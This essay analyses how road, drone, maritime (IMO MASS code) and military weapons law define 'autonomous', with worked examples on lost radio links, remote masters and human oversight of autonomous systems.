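The clearest break with Level 2 is the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla already uses it in some US cities, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" to the public that month. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* reports a price of $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software, which will work only in certain zones. Tesla hasn't finished the software that would let an owner free a stuck car. Tesla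 staff currently move such cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Under SAE's rules, moving a car after it has stopped safely doesn't lower its automation level. Nobody on board a Cybercab can steer or brake, so Tesla can't class its software as driver assistance for an occupant. If a Cybercab hits a parked van while driving itself and needs a tow, Tesla will have to report the crash within five days.

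## No one able to intervene: drone rules

Most of the road laws treat autonomy as a capability of the vehicle, so a supervised vehicle can still count as autonomous. EU drone law uses the exclusion reading instead. Under Article 2(17) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947*, which has applied since 31 December 2020, an operation is autonomous if the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene".

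The EU's framework law on aviation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), defines a "remote pilot" in Article 3(31) as the person responsible for conducting the flight safely. That person either works the controls by hand or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course while "remaining able to intervene" and change it at any time.

Read together, the definitions describe an autonomous operation as one in which a person who is able to intervene is unable to intervene, which is impossible. The wording is faulty, but most readers would understand it, just as they would understand that a house "whose occupant doesn't live there" has no occupant. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, reads the drone definition this way in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026). Britain kept both definitions when it left the EU, and the report describes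 autonomous operations as ones with no remote pilot able to intervene.

Alternatively, "the remote pilot" could mean whoever the operator appointed to the job. The definition would then cover a flight whose appointed pilot can no longer intervene, for example because the radio link has failed.

On either reading, Article 2(17) determines only which duties apply, not whether drone law applies at all. EASA's *Types of drone the Regulation refers to* (2020), from the EU's aviation safety agency, quotes the framework law's definition of an unmanned aircraft, which covers any aircraft "operating or designed to operate autonomously" as well as any that a pilot flies remotely. Uber argued that its cars fell outside California's rules because an operator sat in the driver's seat. A drone company couldn't use that argument, because its drones are covered whether or not a pilot flies them.

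### Naming a pilot or allocating the tasks

The drone regulation has three categories of flight. Flights in the "open" category need no prior permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and normally remain in the pilot's sight. In the "specific" category, the operator usually submits a risk assessment and obtains an authorisation. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those that carry people.

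The rules for the open category exclude autonomous operations without mentioning them. They require the operator to designate a remote pilot for each flight, and that pilot must be able to maintain control. This strictly contradicts the definition of an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so no flight in the open category can be autonomous and comply with the rules. The exclusion is deliberate and does little harm, because operators can apply to fly autonomously in the other two categories.

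In the specific category, the operator must designate a remote pilot for each flight or, for autonomous operations, ensure that the pilot's tasks are "properly allocated" during all phases of the flight. The word "or" prevents a contradiction because an operator who chooses the second option doesn't need anyone who can intervene.

Before take-off, the pilot must check airspace restrictions and the condition of the drone, which a dispatcher or mechanic could do instead. The in-flight tasks are harder to reassign. The pilot must avoid any risk of collision with manned aircraft and end the flight if continuing might endanger people. An employee able to end a dangerous flight would in effect be a remote pilot, so the operation wouldn't be autonomous. The operator can therefore only give this task to the drone, and the regulation doesn't specify whether that counts as allocating it properly.

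The Law Commission found a similar problem in the British version, concluding that an operator would struggle to assign these tasks to a specific actor when there is no remote pilot. It recommends requiring operators to use a drone that can itself avoid collisions, abandon a dangerous flight and keep to its authorised limits. The duty would then fit the definition, because the operator could meet it by choosing a suitable drone before the flight.

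Other provisions do not account for autonomous flight. A company that registers as a drone operator must confirm that its drones "will be operated only by remote pilots" with the right competence. A company that planned only autonomous flights could not truthfully confirm this, unless "operated" covers only operation by people. The regulation also defines flight within visual line of sight by what the remote pilot can see and control. An autonomous flight is therefore always "beyond visual line of sight", even if people on the ground watch it from start to finish.

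### EASA's explanation uses a different test

EASA explains the term differently to the public. According to its *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), an autonomous drone can fly safely without a pilot's intervention because artificial intelligence helps it cope with "unforeseen and unpredictable emergency situations". An automatic drone flies a route the operator set beforehand, and a remote pilot must take over in any situation it wasn't programmed to handle.

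This definition treats autonomy as a capability. SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), an aviation safety reference page, similarly defines an autonomous entity as one that can "independently determine a new course of action" when it has no plan to follow, but adds that the entity must also have the authority to do so.

EASA's test and the regulation's can give opposite answers. Suppose a company's drone can deal with birds, a failing motor or a new crane, and a pilot at a console can override it. The drone is autonomous by EASA's test, but the operation isn't autonomous under Article 2(17). Now suppose another company's drone can only follow a list of coordinates, and the company switches off the radio after take-off. Nobody can intervene, so the operation is autonomous under the regulation. By EASA's test the drone is only automatic and needs a pilot, so this flight is much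 more dangerous than the first.

The difference matters most in the open category. EASA bars autonomous drones from it because they need more technical verification than the category's system can provide. Under the regulation, however, the first company could fly there if its pilot kept the drone in sight and met the other conditions. The regulation is binding, and its approach is better here because a pilot who can take over at any moment makes the flight less dependent on unverified software.

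EASA's sample application form for the specific category has applicants describe the drone's flight modes and lists "automatic" and "autonomous" separately. The first company would have to decide which of the two tests the form uses.

### Forty seconds without a radio link

Suppose an inspection drone is flying at 15 metres per second when its radio link fails for 40 seconds. It flies 600 metres while nobody can intervene. The operator has named a pilot and is authorised only for piloted flights.

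Read literally, Article 2(17) makes this an autonomous operation, because the pilot could not intervene. The pilot also stopped meeting the definition of a remote pilot, which requires the ability to intervene "at any time". The operator would then have flown autonomously without authorisation and without allocating the pilot's tasks. The gap is only about 3% of a 20-minute flight, but Article 2(17) refers to "an operation during which" the pilot cannot intervene and sets no minimum duration, so a one-second gap could have the same effect. Any radio link can fail, so no operator could be sure that a flight would stay piloted.

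The rest of the regulation suggests that its drafters didn't intend this. In the open category, the pilot must be able to maintain control "except in the case of a lost link" or when operating a free-flight aircraft, such as a model glider with no controls. The lost-link exception would achieve little if losing the link made the flight an autonomous operation, which the category doesn't allow. The exception also uses "remote pilot" for a person whose controls have stopped working, which supports the view that the term means the person appointed. The standard scenarios in the specific category, which let an operator declare certain flights instead of applying for authorisation, make the same exception for a lost link.

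Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) addresses the most common version of the problem in *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, its guidance on the same wording. The guidance explains that a pre-programmed emergency procedure, such as an automatic return home after a lost link, "does not constitute an autonomous operation". It also describes an automatic operation as one that follows pre-programmed instructions while the pilot can still intervene. A drone that flies home after losing its link therefore seems to be neither autonomous nor automatic.

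Not all drones turn back at once. If the operator has set this one to wait ten seconds, it flies 150 metres along its original route and then 450 metres towards home. The wait is arguably part of the emergency procedure. It is harder to call it an emergency procedure if the operator has set the drone to ignore the gap in the connection and finish its inspection.

A planned gap in the signal is harder still. Suppose the route passes behind a hill, and the operator knows the signal drops there for 40 seconds on every flight. The drone covers the same 600 metres, but this time the operator has chosen to fly them with nobody able to intervene. On the most natural reading of Article 2(17), that stretch is autonomous, and the operator should have obtained authorisation for it.

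The regulation lets the operator either name a pilot for the flight or allocate the pilot's tasks in an autonomous operation. The Law Commission points out that the regulation does not cover switching between the two mid-flight. The Commission found too little evidence to recommend a general rule allowing such switches. If the government does allow them, it recommends that the rules specify the conditions for a transfer and who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

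Another rule protects people on the ground however lawyers classify the 40 seconds, because it applies whether or not the pilot can reach the drone. In the specific category, the operator must use a drone designed so that a possible failure won't make it leave its operating volume or kill anyone.

### ICAO's definition

In 2011, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, defined an autonomous aircraft as a drone that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". *Autonomous aircraft*, a glossary entry from Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, reproduces this definition. This is also an exclusion reading, but it describes the aircraft instead of the operation and doesn't presuppose that a pilot exists.

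Under ICAO's definition, a drone that temporarily loses its radio link isn't autonomous, because its design still allows intervention. But the definition also excludes a drone that has an override and an unstaffed console, although nobody is there to stop it. The EU definition avoids this weakness by treating the operation as autonomous, since no remote pilot can intervene.

| Flight | EU regulation, Article 2(17) | EASA's explanation | ICAO, 2011 |
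|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route, with a pilot able to take over | Not autonomous | Automatic | Not autonomous |
| Drone copes with surprises, with a pilot able to take over | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Fixed route, link lost for 40 seconds | Autonomous if read literally; the CAA excludes emergency procedures | Automatic | Not autonomous |
| Drone copes with surprises, override fitted, console unstaffed | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
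| Fixed route, no means of intervention on the drone | Autonomous | Automatic | Autonomous |

ICAO used the term mainly to exclude such aircraft from consideration. The same 2011 document describes the remote pilot's functions as essential to safe and predictable flight, and explains that the work did not consider fully autonomous operations. Because the document set no duties for those aircraft, the definition contradicted nothing in it. ICAO's more recent operating standards, published in July 2024, are also for remotely piloted aircraft. According to the Law Commission, they apply from 26 November 2026.

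### Supervisors in place of pilots

Drone companies would like one person to look after many aircraft at once. Some respondents to the Law Commission proposed a new legal role for this person, the "flight supervisor". The Commission rejected the idea for now. A supervisor who can override the drone, even only in exceptional cases, already counts as a remote pilot, and the Commission thought the two roles would be hard to tell apart. It also wanted to keep British law consistent with the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation.

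This definition sets a high threshold for autonomous flight and a low one for piloted flight. Someone who watches 20 drones fly themselves and never touches the controls is the remote pilot of all 20. One of the Law Commission's main reasons for keeping the definition was that it leaves an identifiable person to hold responsible.

The meaning of "able to intervene" also matters more when one pilot supervises many drones. Suppose a pilot has 20 drones, and each needs one minute of attention every hour. The pilot is then busy for 20 minutes in each hour, if no two requests overlap. But if a second drone needs help while the pilot spends 40 seconds on the first, it can fly 600 metres at 15 metres per second before the pilot attends to it. A drone that loses its link also flies on without intervention, but here the controls work and the pilot is busy. The definition doesn't specify whether working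 controls are enough for the pilot to count as able to intervene. The Law Commission would let the Civil Aviation Authority decide case by case how many drones one pilot may handle.

In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The proposal doesn't require a pilot at the controls. The operating company would appoint an operations supervisor, who is in charge of its flights overall, and flight coordinators, who watch the drones and can step in. These roles could still change, because the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline later that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

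In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Badgi (2026) says the rule could make such flights routine in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, and that leadership in "the next era of autonomous aviation" is at stake. Most of these flights wouldn't be autonomous under the EU and British definitions, because a flight coordinator who watches a drone and can change its course would count as a remote pilot. Under the American proposal, that person can still intervene but isn't called a pilot.

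*The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes a conflict between the proposal's promise and fears about safety. The new job titles do little to address those fears, because a flight coordinator with 20 drones would face the same queue of requests as a British remote pilot. Any limit the FAA sets on the number of drones per person will matter more than the titles.

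## Autonomous functions under a human master: ships

The EU's drone rules treat a flight as autonomous only when no pilot can intervene. Under the ship code that the IMO adopted in May 2026, a system can be autonomous while a person is ready to stop it, and every ship should have a human master. The code, resolution MSC.595(111), took effect on 1 July 2026. It is not mandatory, so most of its provisions use "should".

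Clause 4.2 applies "autonomous" to "processes or equipment" that engineers have designed and verified to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions. Clause 4.7 defines a control action as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". Because of the "or", any one of these is enough. A lookout system that gathers and analyses radar data by itself is autonomous in those stages, even if an officer makes every steering decision.

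Clause 4.19 defines a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, as one that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". Clause 4.28 defines overriding a function or system as taking control of it while it is "under autonomous or remote operation".

One of the code's objectives, 1.3.5, is to "require human oversight and control of MASS operations or functions". Clause 8.7 sets out what this means for the crew and remote operators who manage the ship:

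- 8.7.1: They should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, check its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it "if required".
- 8.7.2: They should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task".
- 8.7.3: A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene.
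- 8.7.4: They should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation and take control.

### Friedman's charge

Friedman argues that these oversight clauses contradict the definition. The argument, written in June 2026, is based on a draft because the final text was not yet public. The draft's articles 4.4 and 4.23 correspond to clauses 4.2 and 4.19 of the adopted code, and 8.7 kept its number. Friedman adds that 8.7.2 acknowledges the contradiction but does not elaborate, and that the code's call for minimum crewing on board makes a completely autonomous function even less likely.

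Most of this is inconsistent with the adopted text. Clause 4.2 fits the capability reading, so a person who watches the equipment doesn't make it any less autonomous. The code also defines an "agent" as a human or software responsible for "performing or supervising control actions", so software can steer while a person supervises. The definition of override also counts against Friedman. If the power to override a function stopped it from being autonomous, nobody could override an autonomous function, and half of clause 4.28 would be pointless.

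The crewing argument also fails. The code allows "onboard crew and/or remote operators" to make up the minimum crew, so a ship can meet the requirement with nobody aboard. Clause 8.7.2 states that operating a ship without human interaction "has limitations", but this is a judgement about the technology, not an admission that the definition is inconsistent.

Friedman's doubt about complete autonomy is better founded for voyage planning. The code lists voyage planning among four parts of navigation that "could be autonomous", along with situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Yet a navigation system that receives a voyage plan should not be able to use the plan, or any change to it, until the master has checked and approved it. A system that draws up its own plan should present it in a form the master can approve. Software can therefore do all the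 analysis, but in Baum and Laux's terms the master is a gate for the plan and only a switch for collision avoidance.

Friedman also finds it unclear whether remote operation could be autonomous, with computers on board and ashore communicating without people. The adopted text leaves some room for this, because remote operation means only operation from outside the ship, and a remote agent may be software. But a remote operator is by definition a qualified person, and the master is human. A computer ashore could therefore steer the ship but not command it, and it is unclear under the code whether its steering would count as autonomous, remote or both.

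### One voyage with the master ashore

Clause 8.7.2 is harder to defend, because of the words "always" and "without risk". Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship with autonomous collision avoidance sails at 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. The master works in a remote operations centre, which the code allows because nobody is on board, and remote operators there keep watch.

Before departure the master approves the voyage plan, which lets the ship stray up to one mile from its route. When a fishing boat appears ahead, the ship moves half a mile aside and then returns. Nobody ashore does anything, so the manoeuvre is autonomous even on the conduct reading. Later the ship needs a detour of a mile and a half, and the system should alert the master that the ship has to depart from the plan. If the detour counts as a change to the plan, it also needs the master's approval, while the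 international collision regulations still require the ship to act in time. The code doesn't set which requirement takes priority. A sensible flag state would treat an evasive manoeuvre as part of carrying out the plan.

If another ship approaches head-on, also at 12 knots, the gap closes by 0.4 miles a minute. The master needs four minutes to understand the situation before taking over. At eight miles the ships are 20 minutes from meeting, so a master who starts then has 16 minutes left to act. At two miles they are five minutes from meeting, which leaves one minute, too little for a loaded cargo ship to do much. The master can't take over "without risk" at that point, even with a perfect radio link. The code's software chapter sets a more realistic standard, that people be able to take over "in a time frame that minimizes risk".

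At 02:00 the link fails. The code recommends that connectivity survive any single failure, so this example assumes two faults. The ship keeps avoiding collisions by itself. How long it may carry on normally depends on its *operational envelope*, which describes the whole ship's capabilities and limits, including connectivity. Each system also has its own operational design domain. A system can leave its domain while the ship stays within its envelope, and the code calls this a degraded state.

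If the approved envelope allows ten minutes without a link, the ship covers two miles before it leaves the envelope. It should then enter a predefined *fallback state*, in this case slowing to 4 knots and keeping clear of the main traffic lane. When the link returns at 02:30, the ship has gone another 1.3 miles.

| Stage | What the ship does | Can the master take over? | Is 8.7.2 met, read literally? |
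|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Avoids other ships at 12 knots | Yes, if warned early enough | Only while there is time to take over safely |
| Link lost, 02:00 to 02:10 | Continues as before | No | No |
| Fallback, 02:10 to 02:30 | Keeps clear of traffic at 4 knots | No | No |
| Link restored | Waits for the master, then resumes | Yes, after the master has caught up | Yes, once the master is ready |

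The collision avoidance system is autonomous under clause 4.2 in all four rows.

The ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but the message can't reach them until the link returns. The operators should still know that the link is down, and the ship's approved record lists each fallback state and its conditions of entry, so they can work out what the ship is probably doing. The ship may need a second fallback state, depending on the risk assessment. Anchoring is an obvious candidate, and the code calls for anchors that can be released autonomously or remotely in a fallback state. The ship also has contingency plans beyond its fallback states.

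If communication fails after a security incident such as a cyberattack, the ship should enter a fallback state and stay there until secure control is possible again, even if its envelope allows it more freedom during an ordinary loss of communication.

Any radio link can fail, so a literal reading of 8.7.2 would eventually put every uncrewed ship in breach, even in the situations that the code's own chapters on fallback states and lost links cover. Unlike the drone regulation, 8.7.2 has no express exception for a lost link. A reasonable flag state would read "always" as requiring qualified people on watch and ready, and would accept the fallback state when the link fails. It can do that easily while the code is voluntary. If the same words became binding, the code would cover uncrewed ships, but none could be sure of complying. Clause 8.7.2 would conflict just as much with a ship that people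 steered entirely by remote control, so the definition of "autonomous" isn't the cause.

### The flag state decides which ships count

IMO's announcement of the code, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), describes a ship as autonomous if its technology can control actions without human intervention. However, clause 2.1 mostly determines which ships the code covers. It includes cargo ships within chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, if they have systems that enable autonomous or remote operation, but only "when the Administration deems that compliance with other applicable instruments is impracticable or insufficient". The Administration is the government of the state whose flag the ship flies. The code excludes warships, government ships on non-commercial service and high-speed craft.

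Clause 2.2 then provides that "MASS" in the code means a ship to which the code applies. Chapter 4's definitions give way where the code expressly provides otherwise, so this seems to override clause 4.19. Two kinds of ship show the difference:

- People ashore steer a ship by hand, and none of its functions is autonomous. It can hardly "operate independently of human interaction", but clause 2.1 includes remote operation, so it can be a MASS.
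- Two sister ships have the same autonomous collision avoidance and full crews. One flag state decides that the ordinary rules are good enough, and the other decides that they aren't. Only the second ship is a MASS.

An owner therefore can't avoid the code by arguing, as Uber did, that a vehicle that needs people isn't autonomous. The code applies to each autonomous or remote function "even where persons are on board to handle other functions". An owner can, however, persuade a flag state that the existing rules are enough, or choose a flag state that already accepts this.

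Owners who want to remove the crew have little reason to stay outside the code, because existing IMO rules assume a minimum crew on board and the code gives a flag state a framework for approving something else. An owner who keeps a full crew and adds software that steers has more reason to, because it would avoid an extra certificate, extra surveys and a risk assessment. The preamble does little to clarify whether the code covers such ships. It excludes ships that merely have "enhanced automation", and its test for a MASS is whether autonomous or remote technology augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do. Software that steers replaces some of that work, but so does an ordinary autopilot.

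The flag state can make this judgement function by function. The model certificate has boxes for nine chapters, from navigation to machinery, and the flag state ticks those where it finds the other rules impracticable or insufficient. For ships under 500 gross tonnage, the resolution invites governments to apply the code as far as practicable.

### Four degrees and the modes that replaced them

The adopted code doesn't contain the four degrees of autonomy from IMO's earlier review of the maritime rules, though some press reports say it keeps them. IMO drew up the degrees in 2018 for that review, warning that they were not a hierarchy and that one ship could operate at several degrees on a single voyage. When the review ended in 2021, IMO recommended a future code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy", which may be where the reports come from.

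The degrees mix the question of who controls the ship with the question of whether seafarers are on board. The comparison below between the degrees and the code uses IMO's wording for the degrees.

| Degree in the review | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board | Nearest mode in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with some automated operations | Yes | Autonomous functions with people on board, if the automation meets clause 4.2 |
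| Two | People at another location | Yes | Remote operation with people on board |
| Three | People at another location | No | Remote operation with nobody on board |
| Four | The ship's operating system | Not specified | Autonomous operation, with or without people on board |

At degrees two and three, people control the whole ship remotely, so a ship could reach degree three of "autonomy" without any autonomous functions. The states that carried out the review also read the degrees differently, each developing its own assumptions, according to *Comments on documents MSC 102/5/1, MSC 102/5/7, MSC 102/5/27, MSC 102/5/32* (2022) by IACS, the association of societies that classify and survey ships. IACS cited calls to re-evaluate the degrees and a proposal to look at autonomous functions and tasks instead.

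The adopted code took that second course. A *mode of operation* describes whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and it can change between phases of a voyage. In the example voyage, collision avoidance changes mode if the master takes over, but the ship's other functions don't. Under the degrees, someone would have to decide whether the whole ship had dropped from degree four to degree three. The ship's record also lists who or what supervises each function. The supervisor can sometimes be software. For example, the code allows either a human operator or an independent function to supervise the system that monitors the ship's stability.

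The code keeps only the phrase "to a varying degree" from the old scheme, because IMO copied its 2018 working definition of an autonomous ship word for word into clause 4.19. Dropping the scale could matter for liability. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, which covers the meeting that adopted the code, records one state's suggestion of strict liability for ships with "higher levels of autonomy". The code has no levels, so such a law would need to define them first.

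### Responsible but unable to act

Between 02:00 and 02:30 in the example, the master is responsible for the ship but cannot affect it. The code makes the master responsible for safe operation "at all times". It allows several masters on one voyage but only one at any moment, so somebody always holds the job. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz argues that the risk is therefore more a *capability gap* than a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible. The code can assign responsibility to a person who lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention to carry it out.

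The responsibility in question is operational, and da Luz points out that the code does not determine civil or criminal liability. A capability gap is also not entirely new, since the master of an ordinary ship is responsible even while asleep. But an ordinary ship has an officer on the bridge who can act and wake the master, whereas nobody can reach the uncrewed ship while its link is down.

Da Luz lists what a master needs to close the gap. The master must be able to judge whether a system's output is reliable, but need not be able to reconstruct every step behind it, and must get the information early enough to act on it. The lines of authority between the master, the company and the remote centre must be clear, which is harder when one centre runs several ships. Investigators must also be able to find out afterwards whether intervention was possible. The code addresses most of this. Under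 the code, overrides should be simple, immediate and independent of the system they control, and ships should keep their data for at least 30 days.

The code is weaker on workload because it doesn't state how many ships one person may command, although adding a second ship to a centre may prompt a review of the original approval. When an emergency alarm sounds, the master and other dedicated operators should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master with three ships could not do that properly if one satellite failure cut off all three and two then needed help.

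### The law of the sea

The code and the ships must also conform to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Article 94 requires each state to exercise effective control over ships that fly its flag, and to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers. Da Luz argues that this allows the master to be ashore, because the article is about qualified and effective control and doesn't make the master's legal authority depend on being on the bridge. This is persuasive, but it means that a flag state can't satisfy Article 94 just by naming a master.

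Watchkeeping rules also assume that people are on the ship, so the adopted code lets each flag state treat the remote centre as a location directly associated with the bridge or as part of the machinery space. One delegation told the committee that nobody had enough experience with remote centres to decide this.

Under Article 98, states must require masters to help people in danger at sea. The code accordingly recommends rescue equipment that works without a crew and a safe place for survivors with a way to contact the remote centre. But under another clause, the master should be physically present whenever "crew or persons" are aboard. Suppose the uncrewed ship picks up two fishermen 200 miles from land. Read literally, the clause means the master should then be on the ship, but nobody could get there in time. The drafters were presumably thinking of maintenance workers and passengers,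 and an exception for survivors would fix the problem. Unlike Friedman's contradiction, this one doesn't depend on what "autonomous" means.

Friedman points out that UNCLOS defines pollution as something people do, so a spill that software caused without human intervention might not count. This seems unlikely, because the convention's definition covers what people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly", and people build, launch and supervise these ships. Friedman accepts that keeping a human role might help, though it would make the ship less autonomous. A more practical objection concerns coastal waters, where foreign ships have a right of innocent passage but might lose it if their sensors collect information that threatens the coastal state's security. Friedman notes that the code deals mainly with risks to the ship's systems, and much less with risks the systems create for others.

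### From 2026 to 2032

IMO plans to make the code binding. According to its announcement, in December 2026 a working group will begin designing an "experience-building phase" in which states try out the voluntary code. Work on a mandatory version will follow in 2028, and IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The committee has not yet taken the December decisions. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the letter convening the meeting, schedules it for 14 to 18 December. In proposals already submitted to the committee, South Korea asks for a three-stage process like the one IMO used for its ballast water treaty, Japan asks for a standard feedback form, and the industry group One Sea asks for standardised data and strict deadlines. Japan has also reported on trials with four ships and two remote centres.

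Da Luz argues that the phase should test weak connections, handovers between centres and attempts to override a system under time pressure, and record near misses as well as voyages without casualties. Those tests would also show how to redraft clause 8.7.2, because they would measure how long a master ashore needs to take over and how often the link fails before then. In May the committee decided that the code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks "at this stage". The trials may lead it to reconsider, since a master responsible for several ships will have to leave some of the monitoring to others.

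## No further intervention by an operator: weapons

Military definitions of autonomy, like the ship code, raise the question of whether a machine that acts without people can still be under their authority. Governments are also discussing a treaty that could ban some autonomous weapons, and its definition would decide which weapons the ban covers.

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they could select and engage targets without the operator. A weapon meant to engage only targets that an operator has already selected is *semi-autonomous*, even if it tracks them and steers itself.

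The directive also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is consistent with the definition. The word "can" means that the definition describes what the weapon is able to do, so having an attentive operator doesn't change its category. The word "further" refers only to intervention after activation, and people exercise much of their judgment before then.

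Suppose a missile is 3 kilometres from a warship and closing at 300 metres per second. The crew has ten seconds, and a sailor who had to approve each shot could use most of that time. A captain who checks for friendly aircraft and then switches the ship's gun to automatic has exercised judgment, and the gun fires without intervention after that.

The directive doesn't define how much human judgment is "appropriate", so a decision made hours before the shot could be enough. The main limit is that the weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

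The Department issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) still cites the 2023 edition, which dropped "human" before "operator" but, as Sari points out, defines an operator as a person.

The directive asks for human judgment, not human control, and the difference can matter outside the directive. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports alleged wording from OpenAI's contract with the Department that bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". The directive does not generally require human control, so the clause may restrict very little unless another rule requires it.

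### China's five features

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In a 2018 paper for those talks, China listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon. A weapon must have all five to qualify, and the list was not meant to be complete. The features can be applied in turn to four existing weapons: a ship's gun in automatic mode, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on), a fire-and-forget anti-tank missile and a naval contact mine.

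1. *Lethality.* The weapon must be able to kill. All four can.
2. *Autonomy.* No person may intervene or exercise control during the whole process of carrying out the task. If launching the weapon is part of the process, all four drop out here. If the process starts after launch, they can stay in, at least when nobody touches them.
3. *No way to stop it.* The gun drops out because its crew can order it to cease fire, and so does any loitering munition with an abort link.
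4. *Indiscriminate effect.* The weapon must kill regardless of conditions and targets. The missile drops out because it homes in on the vehicle a soldier aimed it at.
5. *Evolution.* The weapon must learn from its surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected. The mine drops out because it never learns anything.

None of the four is left, and new technology is unlikely to change that soon. A weapon able to learn from its surroundings would normally have the sensors to tell targets apart, while a weapon that explodes against any hull has no means of learning. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch or freezing the software before delivery. Any weapon that met the fourth condition would already be unlawful, because the laws of war prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

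In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them. Under this definition, the ban would have required China to give up almost nothing. In 2022 it used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" weapons, and classed weapons that people can suspend at any time as acceptable.

There is a case for banning a weapon before anyone has it, as the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers roughly did in 1995. But armies could plausibly have wanted blinding lasers, and it is hard to see who would want a weapon that kills at random and can't be switched off.

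China's definition follows the exclusion reading, under which an operator cannot intervene. Banning the weapons it describes is still consistent, because a ban aims to ensure that no such weapons exist. A rule would contradict the definition only if it required operators to be able to stop the covered weapons.

### The old British definition

Under British military doctrine from 2011, reissued in 2017, an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also had to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight and control, "although these may still be present". Because that last clause allows any amount of supervision, the definition never contradicted a duty to supervise.

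Critics objected that the British definition described nothing in existence, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee found that it differed from the definitions most other governments used. The Ministry of Defence's own doctrine acknowledged that no such weapon existed. Britain could therefore say that it had no autonomous weapons and no plans for any, even though Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx guns, which meet the US definition. In 2023 a second Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition, and the government declined.

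The old wording is less empty than it was in 2017 because AI agents can now turn a loose goal into their own plan of action. But officials would still have to decide whether such software "understands" what a commander wants, which is a poor basis for a weapons policy.

### Three weapons, three definitions

In a hypothetical case, a Phalanx-type gun is in automatic mode with a sailor ready to stop it, and an operator has sent two identical loitering munitions to search an area for armoured vehicles. Each munition picks its own target. The operator can abort one munition's dive but not the other's, because an enemy jammed the second munition's link ten minutes after launch.

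| Weapon | US directive | China, 2018 | Britain, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not autonomous: the crew can stop it | Not autonomous: it reacts to radar tracks and understands no intent |
| Loitering munition with a working abort link | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not autonomous: the operator can stop it | Not autonomous |
| Loitering munition with a jammed link | Autonomous | Not autonomous: it can't be stopped, but it doesn't learn or kill indiscriminately | Not autonomous |

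The jammed munition comes closest to China's definition. If the stopping condition were that definition's only requirement, whether the treaty covered a weapon would depend on whether an enemy had jammed it, a version of the lost-link problem in drone law. The munition stays in the same US category when the link fails because it has the same capabilities. If the operator had instead chosen a particular tank before launch, the munition would be semi-autonomous under the directive, whether or not the link failed.

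### The UN group's wording

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its latest text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reproduces the definition in paragraph 25. The definition covers one or more weapons and the technology that works with them, if together they are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

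According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair said for the record that "capable of" applies to everything after it, including the loss of life, and that a system's purpose or primary function is irrelevant. A weapon that can kill is therefore covered even when an army uses it only against equipment.

An exclusion clause removes a weapon from the definition if the attacking personnel have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. The Chair's example was a particular formation that the personnel had identified. If people set only a category and the system picks targets within it, the definition still covers the system.

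Paragraph 25 therefore covers both loitering munitions, whether or not they are jammed, because "armoured vehicles" is a category. It seems to cover the gun too, because the crew sets the kind of threat, the gun selects the target, and a gun that can shoot down a missile can also shoot down an aircraft with a pilot on board.

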